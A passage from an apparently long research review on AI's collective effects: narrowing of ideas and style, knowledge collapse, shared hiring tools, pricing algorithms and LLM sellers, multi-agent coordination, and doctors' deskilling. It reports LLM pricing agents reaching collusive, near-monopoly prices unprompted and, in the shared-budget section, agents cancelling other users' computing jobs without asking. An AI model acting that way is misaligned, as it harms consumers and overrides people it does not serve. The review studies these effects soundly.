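The questions probably caused some of this narrowing, because they included requests for a one-sentence description of the "best" or "most promising" approach. A person who gave the same answer to such a request 50 times would be consistent. Peter and colleagues also measured only what models wrote, so their results do not show whether reading the answers changed how anyone thought about climate policy.

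Switching between chatbots may not restore much variety, because companies train their models on overlapping text. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people (described in Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). On most tests, individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better. But the models' answers resembled one another significantly more than the people's did.

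Models may also learn from each other's output, because people publish text they wrote with chatbots and developers collect some of it to train the next models. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* reviews experiments in which researchers train each model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappears first, and later models may produce a narrow range of text that no longer resembles the original data. Adding human-written text to the training data can prevent this under some conditions.

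Chatbots that search the web can recycle their own answers without any retraining. In simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), answers became less varied when models retrieved documents they had written. Something similar could happen when people write the documents. A journalist writing about the best film of all time might ask ChatGPT for a list and write every word of the article herself. A chatbot that later finds her article would retrieve ChatGPT's list, and a program that detects AI writing would not flag the article. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results can cause the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

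### Chatbots compared with web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) found in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that newer models mostly give more varied answers than older ones, which suggests that recycled text is not yet the main influence on models. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the effective number of claims on each topic. Variety increased over time in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen.

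Wright and colleagues used a different formula for the effective number, the exponential of the entropy:

exp(−Σ p ln p)

This measure gives more weight to rare ideas. When 70% of people in the traffic example choose the congestion charge, the result is 3.6 instead of 2. Ten equally popular ideas still count as 10.

The most varied model, GPT-5, produced an effective 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 in the first 40 pages of Google results, so search was at least 18.7% more varied than the models. The models also drew disproportionately on English sources. In a comparison with Wikipedia, their claims about eight countries reflected the English pages significantly more than the local-language pages for five countries, and significantly less for none.

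These figures describe what people could find, which may differ from what they read. Few people open 40 search results, and someone who reads only the first may learn less than someone who asks a chatbot two questions. The formula also counts false claims as variety, so web pages could score higher partly because they contain more mistakes. Like Peter and colleagues, Wright and colleagues measured text, not its effect on readers.

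### What happens when people write with AI

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment on people, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. A third of the writers had no help, a third could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

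Readers rated stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI model as 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories written without AI help. "Useful" meant suited to the audience and likely to make a publishable book. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity taken beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to convert each story's meaning into numbers and measured how closely it matched the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These shifts are small, but the scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while readers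 get a narrower range of stories. The narrower range is an externality, because each writer has little reason to care whether her story resembles other people's.

The study's design may have exaggerated the similarity. Whenever a writer asked for an idea about the sea, GPT-4 received the same one-line instruction, and writers could not add details or ask for changes. People who put their own interests into a prompt may get more varied suggestions.

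Later experiments generally support both of Doshi and Hauser's findings, that working with AI improves creative performance and makes people's work more similar. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI, and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, puts the increase at 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Another meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found small but consistent gains in creative performance when people worked with AI.

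The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most of the studies available to De Rooij and Biskjaer were of text, so their result may not apply to other media such as music.

Only a few of these studies tested for a lasting effect on people. Participants did new creative tasks after they had finished working with AI, and some of the similarity carried over. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence that using AI changes how people come up with ideas, since stories written with a chatbot's help don't show what the same people would later write without it.

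Other researchers have compared work from before and after chatbots became common. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small drop in variety across such studies, which covered published essays and artworks. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, used personal statements by 372,793 college applicants to test whether AI makes wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. Comparing only vocabulary would miss such narrowing. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, reports that Qiu and colleagues examined real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, sustained drops in variety after new versions were released, though variety increased in some periods. Before-and-after studies show real behaviour over months or years, but they cannot easily separate changes in how people think from changes in the tools they use or in who uses them.

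### Writing style

People may also start to write in the same style, even when they have different things to say. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how this could happen. Each writer has a preferred style but gives some weight to the chatbot's style, perhaps because teachers or reviewers reward it. Over time, the writer settles on a mixture of the two.

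For example, suppose one author prefers short sentences 20% of the time and another 80%, while the chatbot they both use writes them 90% of the time. If both authors give the chatbot's style a weight of 75% and their own preference 25%, the first ends up using short sentences 72.5% of the time (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 90) and the second 87.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 15.

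Retraining the chatbot on what the two authors write does not narrow the gap between them any further. The chatbot gradually moves to the average of their preferences, 50%, and the authors settle at 42.5% and 57.5%. In this model, recycled text changes which style dominates but not how much variety remains, provided everyone gives the chatbot the same weight. The result also depends on authors keeping their original preferences, because the gap would keep shrinking if they came to prefer the style they had adopted.

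Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each one benefits from sounding clear and fluent but ignores the value that other people get from a distinctive voice. The researchers assumed how much that value is worth and tested their model only on simulated writers. They also accept that shared conventions can make writing easier to understand.

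### The range of scientific research

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025, using a language model to identify the 310,957 that had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But when the researchers mapped the papers by subject, random samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than samples of other papers.

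Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison does not support that claim. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and a group that small can be narrower than the rest without reducing the range of science as a whole. That range would shrink only if scientists abandoned other topics to work with AI. The rewards for using AI give them a reason to do so, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

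Shared chatbots also explain little of this pattern, because most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning. The main influence seems to have been the availability of data. AI methods work best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use them gather around the same well-documented problems. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI work, which suggests that many researchers were working on similar questions without building on one another's answers. Hao and colleagues' data on recent generative AI suggest a similar pattern but are preliminary.

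### Knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks whether narrowing could build up over generations until people forget unusual ideas. Peterson models knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. People can pay full price to learn from the whole distribution or pay less to learn from AI, which offers only the middle. What they learn adds to public knowledge, which Peterson estimates from the 100 most recent samples.

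Peterson measures how far public knowledge has drifted from the full distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI is no cheaper than other ways of learning, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. Peterson calculates that the 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

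This result depends on several assumptions. One is that AI leaves out rare ideas, so the simulation cannot show whether real chatbots do. Wright and colleagues found that newer models give more varied answers, which suggests that any such cut-off is not fixed. Another assumption is that people underestimate the value of rare ideas. If they can see that unusual knowledge is valuable, some will do more to get it, which can prevent the collapse. The news site The Decoder points out that the damage also builds up because each generation assumes that the knowledge it inherits is all there is.

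Peterson also treats the full range of ideas as the truth, so any movement towards the middle counts as a loss. That makes sense for folk songs or farming methods, where losing a rare variety means losing knowledge, but less sense for the boiling point of water, where the answers at the edges are wrong.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different kind of collapse, in which people stop adding to shared knowledge because AI saves them the effort of learning. A woman who studies investing for her retirement learns what suits her own circumstances, but she also learns general facts, such as how bonds work, and some of these reach other people. If an AI agent recommends a portfolio for her, she may make a better decision with less study, but she no longer adds to what others can learn. In the model, general knowledge can eventually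 disappear even though everyone gets good personal advice.

Shared knowledge collapses only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut back sharply on learning when they have its help. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) is therefore right to criticise popular accounts that call the collapse mathematically guaranteed. If the advice is less accurate, or people keep learning anyway, capable AI and a large stock of shared knowledge can coexist. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

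Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to chatbots. This decline fits the first step of their argument, but it does not show that programmers collectively know less.

### When similar ideas do harm

If 100 nurses ask for the safe dose of a drug, they should all get the same answer. Variety matters more when nobody knows the answer yet and only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose ten teams are looking for a treatment for the same disease. Each pursues a different idea with a 10% chance of working, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Now suppose a chatbot suggests an idea with a 30% chance of working, and seven teams adopt it while the other three keep their own. If teams with the same idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success falls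 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9³, or 49%.

On average, though, each team's own chance of success has risen from 10% to 24%, so the seven teams have good reason to follow the chatbot. Patients would be better off only if the chatbot's idea had more than a 52% chance of working. Similar answers are most likely to hurt society in situations like this, where people depend on at least one attempt succeeding. With most stories and college essays, readers lose only a little variety.

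The number of people taking part also matters. In the traffic example, each of the nine less popular ideas had ten supporters out of 100 people at first, and about three once 70% had chosen the congestion charge. If AI helped three times as many people take part, each would have ten supporters again, even though the effective number would still be 2. The less popular ideas would be harder to find among all the others, but they would still be there.

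People also choose what to do with a chatbot's suggestions. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did not simply copy GPT-4's ideas, and their stories were only about 5% closer to those ideas than unaided stories were. Whether people follow a suggestion depends partly on who judges the work. Writers have a reason to avoid the obvious suggestion if a publisher is tired of similar plots, but applicants may follow it because an admissions officer rewards a familiar kind of essay. The measurements of model output and the brief writing experiments don't capture these reactions.

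Most experiments so far have kept a human in charge of the work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI systems can increasingly carry out most of the steps themselves, and it studies how variety depends on the stage at which a person contributes. The small effects on variety in existing experiments may not predict the effects when people do so little of the writing.

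### Restoring variety

The simplest remedy is to ask for variety. Peter and colleagues told some widely used commercial models to brainstorm solutions that were as different as possible before choosing one. The answers became somewhat more varied, but the models still rarely mentioned alternative economic systems, and they mentioned clean transport less than before. According to Dolan, Wenger and Kenett tried the cruder remedy of making models choose their words more randomly, and the models began to produce nonsense.

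Giving models outside sources seems to work better. When Wright and colleagues supplied their models with passages from web pages, the effective number of claims per topic rose from about 940 to about 1,600. It rose most for countries with varied search results. The improvement may therefore not last if the web fills with chatbot answers, and Wright and colleagues recommend limiting the amount of AI-generated text in the collections that models retrieve from.

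Developers could also train models differently. Peter and colleagues found that ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, gave more varied answers than general models that had been through later training, but less varied answers than models that had not. They argue for many specialised models instead of a few general ones, though one specialised model is weak evidence for this. Wright and colleagues found that smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones of the same generation, but smaller models are usually less capable. Other researchers are trying to make preference tuning preserve variety. Sourati and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because it may change a model's wording more than its ideas.

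Personalised AI models could also help. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, writers keep more of their differences if each one's chatbot learns from that writer's own work. But personalisation could also limit each user to ideas close to her own, so she would see less of the variety that remains across the population.

Developers may have little commercial reason to make any of these changes, because users can easily tell when a chatbot repeats itself but not when it gives thousands of other people the same good idea.

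## How competent AI systems interact in shared markets

Employers who all screen applicants with the same program may each choose better than before but together miss good people. Research teams that all follow the same chatbot's suggestion can have the same problem. AI systems can also serve the people or organisations they act for well and still produce a bad joint result in other ways. Programs that set prices for competing shops can keep prices high without being told to, and assistants that each work for one person can interfere with each other when those people share a budget or a calendar.

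### Firms that share a hiring tool

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can cause harm without a shock like a crop disease, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

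In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a tool that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool contains one strong candidate and two weak ones. A recruiter ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The tool does better, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. If both firms use the tool, they hire the first two names on the same list, so one of them gets her 80% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently ranks the two remaining candidates and picks her 62.5% of the time.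 One of the firms therefore hires her 81.25% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625), slightly more often than when both use the better tool.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate |
|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 40.6% |
| One uses the tool, the other a recruiter | 47.5% with the tool, 37.5% with the recruiter |
| Both use the tool | 40% |

A firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. A firm that went back to using only its recruiter would do even worse, so neither can fix the problem alone. The best joint result, 85%, occurs when only one firm uses the tool, but each firm would rather be that one.

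Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, there is some more accurate tool that has this effect, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A fresh opinion is then worth more than the next name on the old list.
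- The firm that hires last gets a better person, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

These conditions often but not always hold in standard models of ranking errors. In the commonly used Plackett-Luce model, the first condition never holds and sharing a tool does no harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. A shared tool that is accurate enough also makes up for the loss of a second opinion. If the tool in the example ranked the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, one of the two firms would hire her 90% of the time.

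The losses in their worked cases are small. With three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the tool. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms and tools there are. This holds as long as no hire has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee is weak, and it gets weaker if the rankings are biased against some candidates, but it rules out a collapse in hiring quality when the tools are reasonably sound.

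### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Firms can hire well on average while some good applicants never get a job. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five reject the same good applicant 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵). If they switch to a shared tool that makes this mistake only 15% of the time, each firm rejects fewer good applicants, but they all reject the same ones. Out of 10,000 good applicants, the number rejected by all five firms rises from about 3 to 1,500.

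Kleinberg and Raghavan treat this as separate from the quality of hiring, and one can change without the other. The firms may fill every vacancy with other good people and have no reason to look for the ones they missed.

Assuming that recruiters err independently exaggerates the contrast, because recruiters also share prejudices. Suppose every recruiter rejects the 5% of good applicants who have a long gap in their work history, and wrongly rejects about 16% of the others at random. Each firm's error rate is still 20%, but 5% of good applicants are rejected by every firm even before any of them buys the tool. Adopting it then triples the number of excluded people instead of multiplying it by nearly 500. The harm a shared tool adds therefore depends on how much recruiters already agreed, and on whether it excludes the same people they did.

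### How pricing programs learn to avoid competing

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at competitive prices and $1,500 if both charge more. A station that undercuts the high price attracts extra customers and earns another $700 a day until its rival responds. The rival then matches the cut for two days, which costs the first station $500 a day, before both return to the high price. Undercutting therefore costs $1,000, and it earns $1,400 if the rival takes two days to respond but only about $29 if the rival's software detects the cut within an hour.

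Two sellers who agreed to keep prices high would be breaking competition law. If they reach the same result by watching each other's prices, economists call it tacit collusion, and it is mostly legal. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can find collusive strategies by trial and error.

They used a method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. In the main experiment, two sellers each had 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices they had just charged, so each table had 3,375 cells (15 × 225). After each round, the program updated one cell:

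Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the price the program just tried, and π is the profit it made. The last term is the program's highest estimate of what it can earn from the new situation, s′. The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profits count. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table.

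Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale from 0 (the profit competing sellers would make) to 1 (the profit of a monopolist who owned both):

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Average values of Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the programs learned. If competition would earn each seller $100 and monopoly $200, each would make between $170 and $190. When one seller cut its price, the other typically responded with a period of low prices, and then both gradually returned to the high prices.

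Two results suggest that the programs kept prices high because they had learned to punish price cuts, not because they had learned badly. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs give much less weight to future profits, which should weaken the threat of a price war, Δ dropped to 0.16. Programs that could not store past prices, and so could not punish a cut, also priced almost competitively.

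The main weakness of this experiment as a forecast is how long the programs took to learn. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to reach stable behavior, which would take nearly a century if prices changed every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few shops would let software experiment at random for even a year.

### Language models as sellers

A language model does not need this training, because the text it learned from already includes a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the pricing experiment with two GPT-4 agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Each agent had access to its costs, its recent sales and profits, the prices both sellers had charged over the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation,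 retaliation or that the other seller was a computer.

Within 300 rounds, prices rose well above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on harmless-looking wording in the agent's instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while another pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to a monopolist's.

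Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence, taken from another run, about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes affect pricing, but avoiding price wars is probably not the whole explanation for the high prices, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

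Real competitors seldom run identical software with identical aims, so in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
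| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of difference between sellers made high prices harder to sustain, and so did having more than three sellers. A difference in ability did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. In these experiments, markets with many varied sellers therefore look fairly safe, but markets with a few similar sellers, such as the three petrol stations in a town, do not.

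How a company uses a model to set prices can matter as much as the model itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning programs end up close to competitive prices in this market. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who checked only a company's model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price.

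### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses detailed price data to infer which stations adopted the software, because the researchers had no record of which had bought it. The paper counts a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed suddenly within four weeks: how often the station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was arriving on the market.

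Stations that expect to raise their margins anyway might be more likely to buy software. To reduce the bias this could cause, the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted it, since head offices often help to pay for new technology. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%, according to a summary two of them published under the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

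Several details suggest that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations predict demand. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which had nobody to coordinate with. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. (A margin is only the gap between a station's price and its costs, so drivers' bills rose by much less than 40%.)

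This pattern fits the simulations well, but Assad and colleagues could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. A shared supplier could coordinate prices directly, using data from all its customers, whereas separate programs would have to learn to coordinate from prices alone.

In a lawsuit filed in California in 2026, drivers accuse Kalibrate, a British company that sells pricing software to petrol stations, of helping stations fix prices (Fortune, 2026). One feature allegedly lets nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at the same time. The plaintiffs also say that the stations gained access to confidential information through a common algorithm, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. They are suing only under California's competition law, which the state amended with effect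 from January 2026. No court has confirmed these allegations. If they are true, people planned the coordination, so the case offers little evidence about programs that learn to coordinate on their own.

Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' laws do not cover independent learning. Authorities have traditionally looked for communication between competitors, and a station that buys software on its own has not communicated with anyone.

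### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

Agents that serve different people can also do harm by coordinating too little. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. The team's agents could send each other messages. There were four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers run computing jobs overnight on a shared budget that is too small for all of them.
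- Four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all four.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which can see them only by moving someone else's routine appointment.
- Groups of friends or colleagues place a joint food order or book a trip, and one of them has a special request, such as paying more so that the others pay less.

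The table gives results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Shared software | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Shared software | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

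In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The software setting comes closest to competent agents getting in each other's way. Each agent pushed its own user's correction, even when others were more important. Among pairs of corrections that a team completed, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. The researchers then told every agent the release manager's priorities and added a lead agent, which began by dropping the least important correction. With these changes, the teams achieved 97% of the best possible value.

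Much of the gap elsewhere came from agents that also served their own users poorly. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Better-designed agents and platforms could avoid many of these coordination failures without any change in users' goals.

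More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when agents could not message each other and relied on the shared patient notes and calendar (81%, compared with 70% on the same runs). Clear rules helped more. When every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team succeeded 95% of the time. This was higher than the coordinator's success rate, but the coordinator had not received these instructions.

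The best outcome for a group can also be bad for one of its members. In the computing setting, some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times per run on average. These runs usually scored higher because the budget went to more valuable work. But a researcher may still object to a colleague's agent cancelling her experiment, even if the group does better overall.

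Agents can also waste a shared resource by making the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents saw the same record and decided separately whether to request a resource. With the model Sol, the groups completed an average of 6.0 out of 8 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group also saw a different number, but fell to 5.1 when all nine saw the same number. Across all groups, agents requested the resource almost equally often in these two conditions. The different numbers helped because they stopped agents in the same group from all making the same choice, much as independent recruiters help firms that would otherwise work from the same list. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice every time regardless of the numbers.

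### How well simulations predict real markets

A single coordinator is a sensible standard for a clinic, where all patients gain from a well-run calendar, but a bad one for petrol stations, where one agent that set every station's prices would be a monopolist. Better communication between agents could therefore reduce waste in scheduling but raise prices among competing sellers, so results from shared calendars do not carry over to those markets.

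The pricing simulations leave out much of what disrupts coordination between real sellers. In the simulations, costs and demand are mostly stable, few sellers compete, and new ones don't enter when profits are high. German petrol stations meet these conditions unusually well, because they sell nearly identical products to local customers and must publish their prices. The agreement between the simulations and the German data is therefore good evidence about similar markets, but much weaker evidence about markets for clothes or furniture.

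For pricing software to keep prices high, sellers also have to adopt it and not override it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports only limited evidence that a pricing algorithm helped sellers keep prices high in an experiment where participants could choose whether to adopt it. Participants kept overriding the algorithm and undercutting its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The researchers suggest that this result may be a lower bound on the risk, since firms would adopt such algorithms more readily if they expected them to be profitable.

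AI can also make sellers compete harder. The language models that Bichler and colleagues tested with summarised data earned more than slower learning programs by undercutting them. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms set both prices and bids for advertising. This can happen when the algorithms learn not to outbid each other for adverts, which leaves sellers with lower costs to pass on.

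Shopping agents could strengthen competition by reducing the time and effort it takes to compare sellers. Suppose such agents sent twice as many customers to the cheaper petrol station, so that undercutting earned an extra $1,400 a day instead of $700. If a rival took a day to respond, the gain would now exceed the $1,000 cost of the price war. But if the rival responded within an hour, the gain would be only $58, and prices would stay high. The public price data that help a shopping agent find the cheapest station also help the rival's software detect the price cut.

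## How delegation to AI can erode human skill and influence

*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the word "enfeeblement" for people becoming dependent on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Sometimes this does little harm, as when a driver forgets local petrol prices because her shopping agent always finds the cheapest. But a doctor who relies on software to find growths in her patients' bowels may get worse at finding them herself, which matters whenever the software is unavailable or misses one. This can happen even when the software works as intended, because the more reliable it is, the less reason the doctor has to keep practising.

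Delegation to AI could also reduce people's influence across whole societies. Governments and companies need people to staff offices, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives people some influence over them. If AI systems did most of that work, people might have less say even if they kept all their current legal rights. Researchers can measure skill loss with exams and hospital records, but the loss of influence is so far mostly a prediction.

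### Colonoscopies with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as she works. Patients whose doctors are good at finding adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

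Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study of skill loss in August 2025, and Bengio and colleagues cite it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how four Polish centres introduced AI detection software while their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

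The 6% often quoted from this study is a fall of 6 percentage points, which means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. In relative terms, the rate fell by about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the real fall could be much smaller or larger than 6 points.

The study was not randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed. For example, if doctors reserved the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would have dropped without any loss of skill. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not adjust for everything, and three months on either side is too short to rule out seasonal changes. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, and it treats this study as an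 early signal.

With the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, according to Healthcare in Europe. That was 3 points higher than their rate without it in the same months, but 3 points lower than their rate before they started using it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, pointed out that this might affect how to interpret earlier randomised trials in which the software raised detection rates. If using AI had made the doctors in those trials worse at working alone, the trials overstated the benefit.

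Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish figures are for adenomas, so only the changes along each row can be compared.

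| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the Norwegian doctors, only the inexperienced ones improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. They kept no measurable advantage once the software was gone, but neither group got measurably worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed from Poland's because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor used to the software may look less carefully when it is off, but become careful again once she stops using it. The experienced Norwegians also benefited little from the software, so they may never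 have relied on it much.

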